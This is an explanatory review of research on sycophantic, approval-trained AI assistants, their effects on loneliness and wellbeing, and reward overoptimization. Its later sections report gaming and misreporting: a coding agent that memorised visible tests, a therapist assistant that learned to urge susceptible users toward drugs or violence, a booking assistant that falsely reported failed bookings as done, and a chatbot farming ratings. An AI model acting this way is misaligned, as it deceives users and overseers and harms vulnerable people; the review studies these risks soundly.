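These comparisons are observational. Few people rate anything, and the same users might have liked a more careful answer just as much. A risky conversation can also be harmless or even helpful.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass the users' preferences on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. The developers had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it means the reward model won't fix the problem.

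### Thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most surprising evidence on the other side. The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide money between savings and shares, or what a taxpayer owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot or after about three minutes with one, which was either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

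The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person already wanted to do. If people had simply followed it, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Instead, those leaning towards a higher number came down by 0.113 SD and those leaning towards a lower one went up by 0.103 SD:

change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22 SD

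Without AI, the gap was 1.03 SD, so the chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

Convergence isn't always an improvement, since two people can reasonably want to give different amounts to a stranger. But on questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 SD. The convergence may have been overestimated, because three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who started at one extreme could move only towards the other. When the researchers used participants' stated certainty for those tasks instead, the estimate fell to 0.13 SD.

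With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations were supporting ones, and the convergence almost disappeared. The extra flattery therefore pushed people towards what they already wanted, as critics would expect, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the advice.

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. These differences are tiny, and other qualities mattered more. Participants rated chatbots 0.18 points more useful when they ran on GPT-5.2 than when they ran on the older GPT-4o.

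### An assistant that disagrees

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, an ordinary version had no special instructions, and two others were instructed to be mildly and strongly sycophantic. The researchers first had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers to factual questions. By the end, the objective version was still right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

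Two hundred people then discussed topics such as the four-day week, each with one of the four versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, people were 0.64 points less satisfied with it than with the ordinary version and trusted it 0.52 points less. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Nobody in the discussions chose a wrong answer over a right one, and the question of a four-day week has no correct answer. People may also have rated the objective version lower because it came across as cold. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version, the one people liked least, added the most words on average, but their emails were not measurably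 better or worse than anyone else's.

### How the results fit together

The experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things.

| Experiment | Comparison | Which people rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Endorsing or disapproving | Endorsing, by 0.46 points out of 7 for quality |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or objective | Ordinary, by 0.64 points out of 5 for satisfaction |
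| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic or ordinary | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or ordinary | Ordinary, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness |

Cheng and colleagues matched their endorsing AI to commercial models, so it should be grouped with the ordinary versions in the other experiments. People seem to prefer the usual amount of agreement to a more critical assistant, but they gain nothing from more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that companies may already have matched their models to users' tastes, and that the market isn't pushing towards more flattery. That is reassuring about the future, but we would also expect this result if companies had already optimized for approval. It doesn't show that the amount of agreement users prefer is best for them.

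Whether it is good for them probably depends on what they ask. In the thirty decisions, the chatbot had all the relevant facts and could point out something the person had overlooked, even while agreeing with them. In a quarrel, it has only one person's account, so it has less to add, and the user may get little from it besides a verdict.

Users may also allow for flattery they expect. Conlon and Schwardmann set this out in a formal model, which in simplified form is

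advice the user infers = advice the user hears − slant the user expects

Suppose an AI's honest advice would be to put $50 of every $100 into shares, but it shifts the figure by $15 towards whatever the user prefers. A bold investor hears $65 and a cautious one hears $35. If both expect a slant of $15, both correctly infer that the honest figure is $50. If they began at $80 and $20, and each settles halfway between their own view and the inferred advice, they end at $65 and $35, and the gap between them falls from $60 to $30. If the slant grows to $25 while they still expect $15, they infer $60 and $40 and end at $70 and $30, so the gap falls only to $40.

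Even someone who takes the slanted advice at face value can become more moderate. If both investors believed the original advice of $65 and $35, they would end at $72.50 and $27.50, a gap of $45. In this example, flattery moves the investors further apart only when the advice is more extreme than what they already thought, such as if the AI told the bold investor to put in $95. The users whose suspicions Claude confirmed, and who then built more elaborate theories on its answers, may have received answers more extreme than their own views.

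Some evidence suggests that people make this allowance. In the decisions experiment, those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and describes users who proposed bad ideas on purpose to see if it would object, pretended to be someone else, or checked its praise against another chatbot. But people who discuss sycophancy on Reddit are unusually alert to it, and some of them wanted the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or in distress. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the endorsing AI as "objective" or "fair", and people who believe that have no reason to discount its praise.

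The evidence suggests that people sometimes approve of answers that serve them badly, most clearly when they want to hear that they are right and can't easily find out that they are wrong. It doesn't support the idea that people always want more flattery, or that a flattering assistant is usually worse than no assistant.

### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their thirty tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

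Models side with users more often on opinions and personal matters. In tests by Naveed and Fain, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions sided with the user's stated opinion between 72% and 80% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about 50% of the time. They also gave it 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. In a quarter of them, it told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

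Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured real use instead. In about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives, Claude was sycophantic in 9%. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, and it rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things changed too, and Claude also did the measuring.

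These percentages shouldn't be used to rank companies, because Anthropic counted whole conversations that an AI judged too agreeable, while Naveed and Fain counted answers to questions written to provoke agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used sycophancy test, cites evidence that models also score quite differently when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It adds that researchers usually have an AI judge what counts as sycophantic without checking whether people would agree.

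### What would settle the question

None of these studies asked people to rate the same advice both when they received it and after they knew how it had turned out. Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision or quarrel and randomly assign them to use no AI, an ordinary assistant, a more flattering one, or one that is as warm as the ordinary assistant but more willing to disagree. Participants would rate the advice that day and again a month later. In quarrels, researchers would also question the other person. They would need to check facts independently too, because someone who has come to believe something false may still be pleased with the advice a month later.

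To detect a difference of 0.1 SD between any two groups, each group would need about 1,570 people. If the franker assistant got lower ratings on the day but higher ones a month later, and its users fared better, immediate approval would be a misleading target. If people liked it as much as the ordinary assistant from the start, Naveed and Fain's objective version probably got poor ratings because of its tone, which developers could fix without making the assistant less honest. If the ordinary assistant got the best ratings both times, and its users fared better than people without AI, there would be much less reason to worry about approval. Detecting effects that build up over weeks of use would take a longer trial, and an average could still hide a model that flatters only the people who fall for it.

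Only a developer can test the training itself. To do so, it would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether user ratings count towards the reward, then randomly assign users to one or the other. OpenAI came close to this in April 2025, but it changed several other things too.

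## Does using AI assistants leave people worse off?

In 2026, researchers tested AI assistants as they had tested Facebook, by paying some users to stop. People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but their mood didn't clearly improve. In other trials, people kept talking to an AI while researchers varied its behavior or the topics discussed. These trials also found little lasting effect on mood, though in one, a flattering AI made people less satisfied with human company.

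### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

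Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that quit AI for two weeks than in the one-day group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. The two-week group also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 SD, and felt better supported, by 0.10 SD. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely.

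In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, the emotional state and broader wellbeing of people who gave up AI didn't change significantly, but the trial was too small to detect an effect the size of quitting Facebook's. The researchers planned it to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations (SD), five times the gain from quitting Facebook in 2020. Two weeks after the trial, emotional state was 0.08 SD better among people who had quit AI, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. Giving up AI may therefore have improved mood as much as giving up Facebook did, or it may not have improved mood at all.

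The two groups also dropped out at different rates. In the two-week group 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the second only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their departure would make quitting look better than it was. With equal dropout, the extra people who left would have made up about 13.5% of the one-day group's finishers. To account for the whole effect, their loneliness would need to have been lower than the other finishers', relative to where each started, by

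0.10 / 0.135 ≈ 0.74 SD

That is a large difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result. Zhao and colleagues also got similar estimates when they reweighted the answers to account for dropout. But the interval comes so close to zero that a much smaller difference between leavers and stayers could make the result inconclusive.

Like participants in the social media trials, these people knew whether they had quit, and they had all agreed to quit for a fixed payment, in this case $40 a week. Anyone who needed AI badly for work would probably have refused.

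### Asking a colleague instead

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Most participants didn't treat ChatGPT as a friend, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that assistants replace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or trying out an idea on a colleague.

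In written answers at the end of the trial, 7.7% of those who had quit AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 18.8% mentioned seeking more contact with people in general. Around 42% had noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 9% said the changes were mixed or for the worse.

People who had been using ChatGPT longer benefited more from quitting, possibly because they had gradually stopped asking others for help. People who used it for more hours a day would be expected to benefit more too, since they should have been missing more conversations with other people, but they benefited no more than lighter users. Participants estimated their own hours, and may have done so too roughly to show a pattern.

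If this explanation is right, training on approval didn't cause the loneliness. An honest assistant that gives someone a good recipe replaces a call to their mother just as a flattering one does, and a more accurate assistant might replace even more calls. But approval training could fail to correct the problem, because ratings wouldn't reveal it. Someone who gets a good recipe has every reason to press thumbs-up, and may never think about the call they didn't make.

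### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

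People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socializing less, even after the researchers accounted for their levels at the start. This doesn't show that the chatbot was responsible, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might talk for longer. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without AI for comparison, and the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain both declines.

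The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less alarming, because the more engaging version of the product was not obviously more harmful. People assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for people assigned text. Yet for a given amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This advantage disappeared among the heaviest users. It is also less certain than an ordinary randomized result, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voice had changed.

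Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how "relationship-seeking" an AI is, a quality that ratings might well reward. A more relationship-seeking AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. They made the AI more relationship-seeking by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it wrote, and colder by subtracting the same pattern. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

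In the first conversation, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet over the month, users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

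The evidence for this separation between liking and wanting is mixed. Sadness at the end of conversations rose for every version, though faster for the warm ones, and mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to like the AI less while missing it more. But 41% came to like it less overall and 68% came to miss it more, so if the two trends were unrelated, the share showing both would be

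0.41 × 0.68 ≈ 0.28

The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern. About one more person in 11 developed it when people talked about their feelings with a warm version than when they discussed politics with a cold one.

After four weeks, the warm versions had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD better, but that could easily be due to chance. The topic seemed to matter slightly more. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects had 0.06 SD worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics.

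Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who collect ratings after single conversations will overestimate how much people will like a warm AI in the long run. Their results support this, but users still preferred the warm versions after a month, and they preferred a moderately warm version to a very warm one from early on. A developer who waited four weeks to collect ratings would therefore see a weaker preference for warmth, but would still make the model fairly warm.

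### Advice and flattery

People often act on what an AI suggests. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about their health, career or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high.

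Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 on a combined wellbeing score. At the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.04. The advice may still have helped. Both groups talked to an AI and received suggestions, so the trial can't show how either would have fared without an AI. A combined wellbeing score also might not change even if the advice cured someone's backache. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, though the model produced very few.

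*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what critics of approval training fear. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. The three AIs were the same model with different instructions. Over three weeks, the participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, many involving a questionable decision, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

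By the final weeks, people using the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Over the whole study, they rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people using the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with others as before, and their mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues think people compared their friends with the AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

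Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people briefly try all three versions and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer that followed users' choices would therefore have picked the version that left people less satisfied with human company.

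The result deserves some caution because satisfaction was not one of the trial's four main outcomes, and three of those four, including whether people felt understood by others, showed no significant change. The neutral version was also unusually cool because the researchers used a second AI to remove validating language from its replies. Conversations with an ordinary assistant might fall somewhere between the two versions. The researchers also chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, while most people usually ask assistants about other things.

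### Companions

A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and most of them had used a general-purpose assistant.

The best evidence in favour of AI companions is that they relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, some of them De Freitas's own, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. Companions helped mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of use, the relief recurred each day but didn't build up, so companions may ease loneliness temporarily without resolving it.

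De Freitas also describes a six-week trial in which a companion app designed to support wellbeing made college students happier and less lonely than students who received nothing. Some of the benefit could have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. In another trial, people who texted a randomly chosen person every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

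Averages could miss the most important benefits of AI assistants, as they can miss the worst harms of social media. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped stop them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check whether they are right, but if even a few are, that matters more than a small change in average mood.

Evidence that companions do lasting harm comes mostly from following users over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up heavy use tended to have lower wellbeing, and the researchers attribute most of this to spending less time with other people. The links are weak. Chatbot use 1 SD more intense went with 0.17 SD less time with people in person,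 and 1 SD less time with people went with wellbeing about 0.14 SD lower. Multiplied together, these give

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

The order of events is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues took all three measurements from the same follow-up survey, so someone whose friends had moved away could have spent less time with people, felt worse and then turned to the chatbot for company. More intensive use of the app at the start had no clear direct link to wellbeing a year later. And 63% of the original users didn't answer the second survey, which could have biased the results in either direction.

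Surveys of young people have the same problem. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier. About six in ten of those surveyed said they often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely.

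Feeling close to an AI may also do little to reduce loneliness in general. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) surveyed 467 people who used AI socially. Those with the closest bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but the strength of the bond was only weakly related to how lonely people were. Because this was a single survey of people who had chosen to use AI this way, it can't show how they would have felt without it.

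The studies suggest that AI companions can ease loneliness in the short term, but there is little evidence of a lasting benefit. Likewise, in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, even the warm versions that people became attached to had no measurable effect on their loneliness.

### Time saved and problems solved

Nearly all of these studies measure how people felt, so, like the research on social media, they leave out practical benefits such as help understanding a diagnosis.

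Zhao and colleagues considered whether AI might make people less lonely by helping them finish work sooner, leaving more time for friends. If that were the main effect, people who stopped using AI should have worked longer and socialized less. Instead they socialized more, and their working hours didn't clearly change. But the trial didn't measure how much work they got done, so they may have fallen behind. Employers may also fill the time AI saves with more work.

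The payment was also too low to attract the people who would lose the most by giving up AI. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour and agrees to give up AI for $40 a week can't expect to lose more than about two hours' worth of benefit. A programmer or freelance translator who saves a day a week with AI would have turned the offer down. So the trial may describe the social harms of AI for ordinary users fairly well while leaving out those who gain the most from it. Zhao and colleagues want developers to build assistants that help people work with each other, and they don't recommend giving up AI.

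Better advice may help a little. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people whose AI had information about their circumstances were slightly more likely to follow its advice than people whose AI didn't, and their wellbeing was 0.05 higher at the follow-up, about the same as the effect of quitting Facebook or Instagram. But they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies.

### How the effects compare with social media's

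The table lists the main randomized results for AI assistants alongside those for social media. "Better" and "worse" compare people who got the change in the second column with people who didn't.

| Trial | What the researchers changed | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 midterm trial | Four weeks without Facebook | Wellbeing | 0.09 SD better |
| 2020 election, Facebook | Five more weeks without Facebook | Emotional state | 0.060 SD better |
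| 2020 election, Instagram | Five more weeks without Instagram | Emotional state | 0.041 SD better |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI assistants, compared with one day | Loneliness | 0.10 SD better |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, two weeks after the trial | Emotional state | 0.08 SD better, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues | Different ranking of social media posts | Wellbeing | 0.003 SD worse, not significant |
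| Kirk and colleagues | Warm AI instead of cold | Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional topics instead of politics | Emotional health | 0.06 SD worse |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation about a problem instead of hobbies | Wellbeing | 0.02 worse on a combined score, not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic AI instead of neutral | Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 SD worse |

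The 0.10 SD for AI and the 0.060 SD for Facebook don't show that AI is worse, because the first is for loneliness and the second is for happiness, depression and anxiety. The closest match is emotional state, but the AI trial's estimate is too imprecise to determine which product has the larger effect. The 0.20 SD for sycophancy is also larger than it would be on the usual scale, because Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference by the spread in people's average answers over three weeks, which vary less from person to person than single answers do.

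The AI deactivation trial and the Facebook and Instagram trials changed only people's access to a product. In the other trials, people kept the product and researchers changed part of it. For AI, they changed the instructions, the voice, the model's internal activity or the topic. None of these trials changed the training target, so none can show how much of an assistant's effect comes from training it on approval. Evidence that sycophancy does harm can't show this either, because Yang and colleagues found that models were already highly sycophantic before preference training began.

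A developer could separate the effect of training on users' ratings from the effect of having an assistant by comparing three groups: people with an assistant trained on ratings, people with one trained without them, and people with no assistant. Suppose that after six months, the first group was 0.10 SD lonelier than the group with no assistant, and the second was 0.08 SD lonelier. Having any assistant would then account for 0.08 SD, and training on ratings for only another 0.02 SD.

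Like a trial of ranking algorithms, this trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.02 SD. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run one that large. If the two assistants left people equally lonely, developers couldn't reduce loneliness by changing how they use ratings, and they would have to look for other ways to keep people asking each other for everyday help, such as recipes.

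## Does a more capable assistant make the problem better or worse?

If developers keep optimizing a fixed target, theory mostly predicts that a more capable assistant will get better at winning high ratings without meeting users' needs. Experimental results are more mixed, partly because the models that judge answers can improve too.

### When the target leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several goods and a machine whose target includes only some of them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing for its target eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, whichever goods the target includes.

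Suppose someone has ten free hours a week, which they divide between talking to an assistant and seeing friends. The first hour of each is worth more than the last:

total good = √(hours with the assistant) + √(hours with friends)

The developer trains the assistant on ratings of its conversations, and those ratings don't account for the user's friends. As the assistant gets better at earning high ratings, the user spends more of the week talking to it.

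| Hours with the assistant | Hours with friends | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An assistant that could attract only three more hours of this person's time would do them some good, and early tests would correctly show that benefit. A more capable one would attract more hours and leave them worse off than before.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

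1. People want more of every good, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.
2. No good can grow or shrink without limit while the total stays above a given level.
3. At least one omitted good can fall low enough to do serious damage.
4. The machine pursues the same target indefinitely.

These assumptions may not hold for an assistant. If the person always kept two hours for friends, they would end up no worse off than at the start. An assistant might also save its user time, but free time would have to grow from ten hours to 18 a week before spending all of it with the assistant was as good as the original week. Developers also change their targets, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update.

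Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two remedies can work. One is for the machine to leave the omitted goods untouched. The other is for the person to keep resetting the target to whichever goods currently matter most, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources or move faster than people can react. In the example, the developer would start rewarding time with friends once the assistant took up more than five hours. But a developer who sees only ratings of conversations wouldn't know when the assistant had passed five hours.

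Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reached a harsher conclusion. A capable enough AI pursuing a fixed target based only on outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in their model because great damage takes competence. They also proved that limiting the AI's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. In both models, capability helps up to a point and then hurts, but neither can be used to locate that point for a real chatbot.

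### Pushing a reward model too hard

Experiments with reward models show a similar rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model to stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized an assistant against one of these, and had the stand-in grade the results. As they optimized harder, the stand-in's grades rose and then fell. When the assistant wrote many answers and the small reward model picked the best, the grades followed

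true quality = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the assistant's usual ones, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, so a developer who overshoots by a factor of two gains nothing.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Making the assistant larger did not make the problem worse. An assistant with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the reward model overestimated both by about the same amount. This comparison of two sizes of an old model is limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that a more capable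 assistant always exploits its reward model more.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra data helps. The greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

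√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K, which equals d², is how far the developer lets the assistant drift. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift risks exploiting the reward model's errors. To double the safe drift, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. If the formula held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would increase the possible gain by only about 40%.

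So even a company with hundreds of millions of users can't safely optimize much harder just by collecting more ratings. The formula also assumes that ratings differ from what matters only by noise, so it leaves out any harm that raters never notice.

Coding provides a test with more recent models, because researchers can check whether a program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. More capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, but even the best had some gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the visible tests.

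The gap also grew with the size of the task, widening at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program. Some of this may be lack of skill, since a program can fail a hidden test even if the agent didn't game anything. But if people trust better models with longer jobs, they could lose some of the benefit of switching to them.

Reviews of the research disagree about whether reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developer wanted, gets worse as models become more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that its risks "scale directly with model capabilities". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale. It cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and a closely related model with more reinforcement learning did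 so 13.9% of the time. Because the models are so closely related, their training probably explains the difference better than their size.

### Finding the users who are easiest to please

An assistant trained on users' ratings can raise its score by treating some users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated patients preferred sound advice, but a few gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged them to take drugs, steal or become violent. Even when these patients made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately.

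To target susceptible users, an assistant has to recognize who will respond well to bad advice, so a more capable one might do it better. The harm is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it sometimes made the manipulation subtler. For example, a travel-booking assistant had learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

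The researchers invented these users and deliberately gave them preferences that an assistant could exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied real users. The team, at Meta, trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

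In a live test, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7%, while helpfulness scores fell by 4%. A weight of 0.3 increased hearts by 28%, while helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users have few facts to check an answer against.

Users often left a heart as they said goodbye, and the chatbot learned to get hearts by saying "bye". The version with the highest weight said it about four times as often as the original, occasionally in consecutive replies, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Approval and engagement conflicted here, since a company that wanted longer conversations would not train its chatbot to end them.

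Anyone reading the transcripts could spot this trick, but a more capable model might find one that nobody notices. Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user, so their results don't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

### Changing what people want

An assistant could also raise its ratings by changing the user's standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants to eat healthily and has an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction. To put invented numbers on this, suppose Alice rates her meals by

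rating = w × health + (1 − w) × taste

A salad scores 9 for health and 5 for taste, and a burger scores 2 and 10.

| | Salad | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's original standard (w = 0.7) | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Her standard after months of suggestions (w = 0.2) | 5.8 | 8.4 |

If Alice moves from salads to burgers as her standard changes, her ratings rise from 7.8 to 8.4, and the company would conclude that its assistant had improved. By her original standard, though, her meals have fallen from 7.8 to 4.4. The company can't see this in the ratings because Alice always rates her meals by her current standard.

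It isn't obvious which standard should count. If an assistant taught someone to enjoy opera, their ratings could follow the same pattern, and most people would call that a benefit. But common training methods treat preferences as fixed, so they can reward an AI for influencing users' preferences whether or not the change is good for the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a commercial version of this "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes in a profitable direction, then appears to be serving those wishes. A more capable model would be better at finding the arguments that persuade a particular person.

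There is little direct evidence that training on ratings does this. The warm AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased people's interest in having an AI companion. But the researchers had set its warmth themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training on ratings would produce an AI that exploits this effect.

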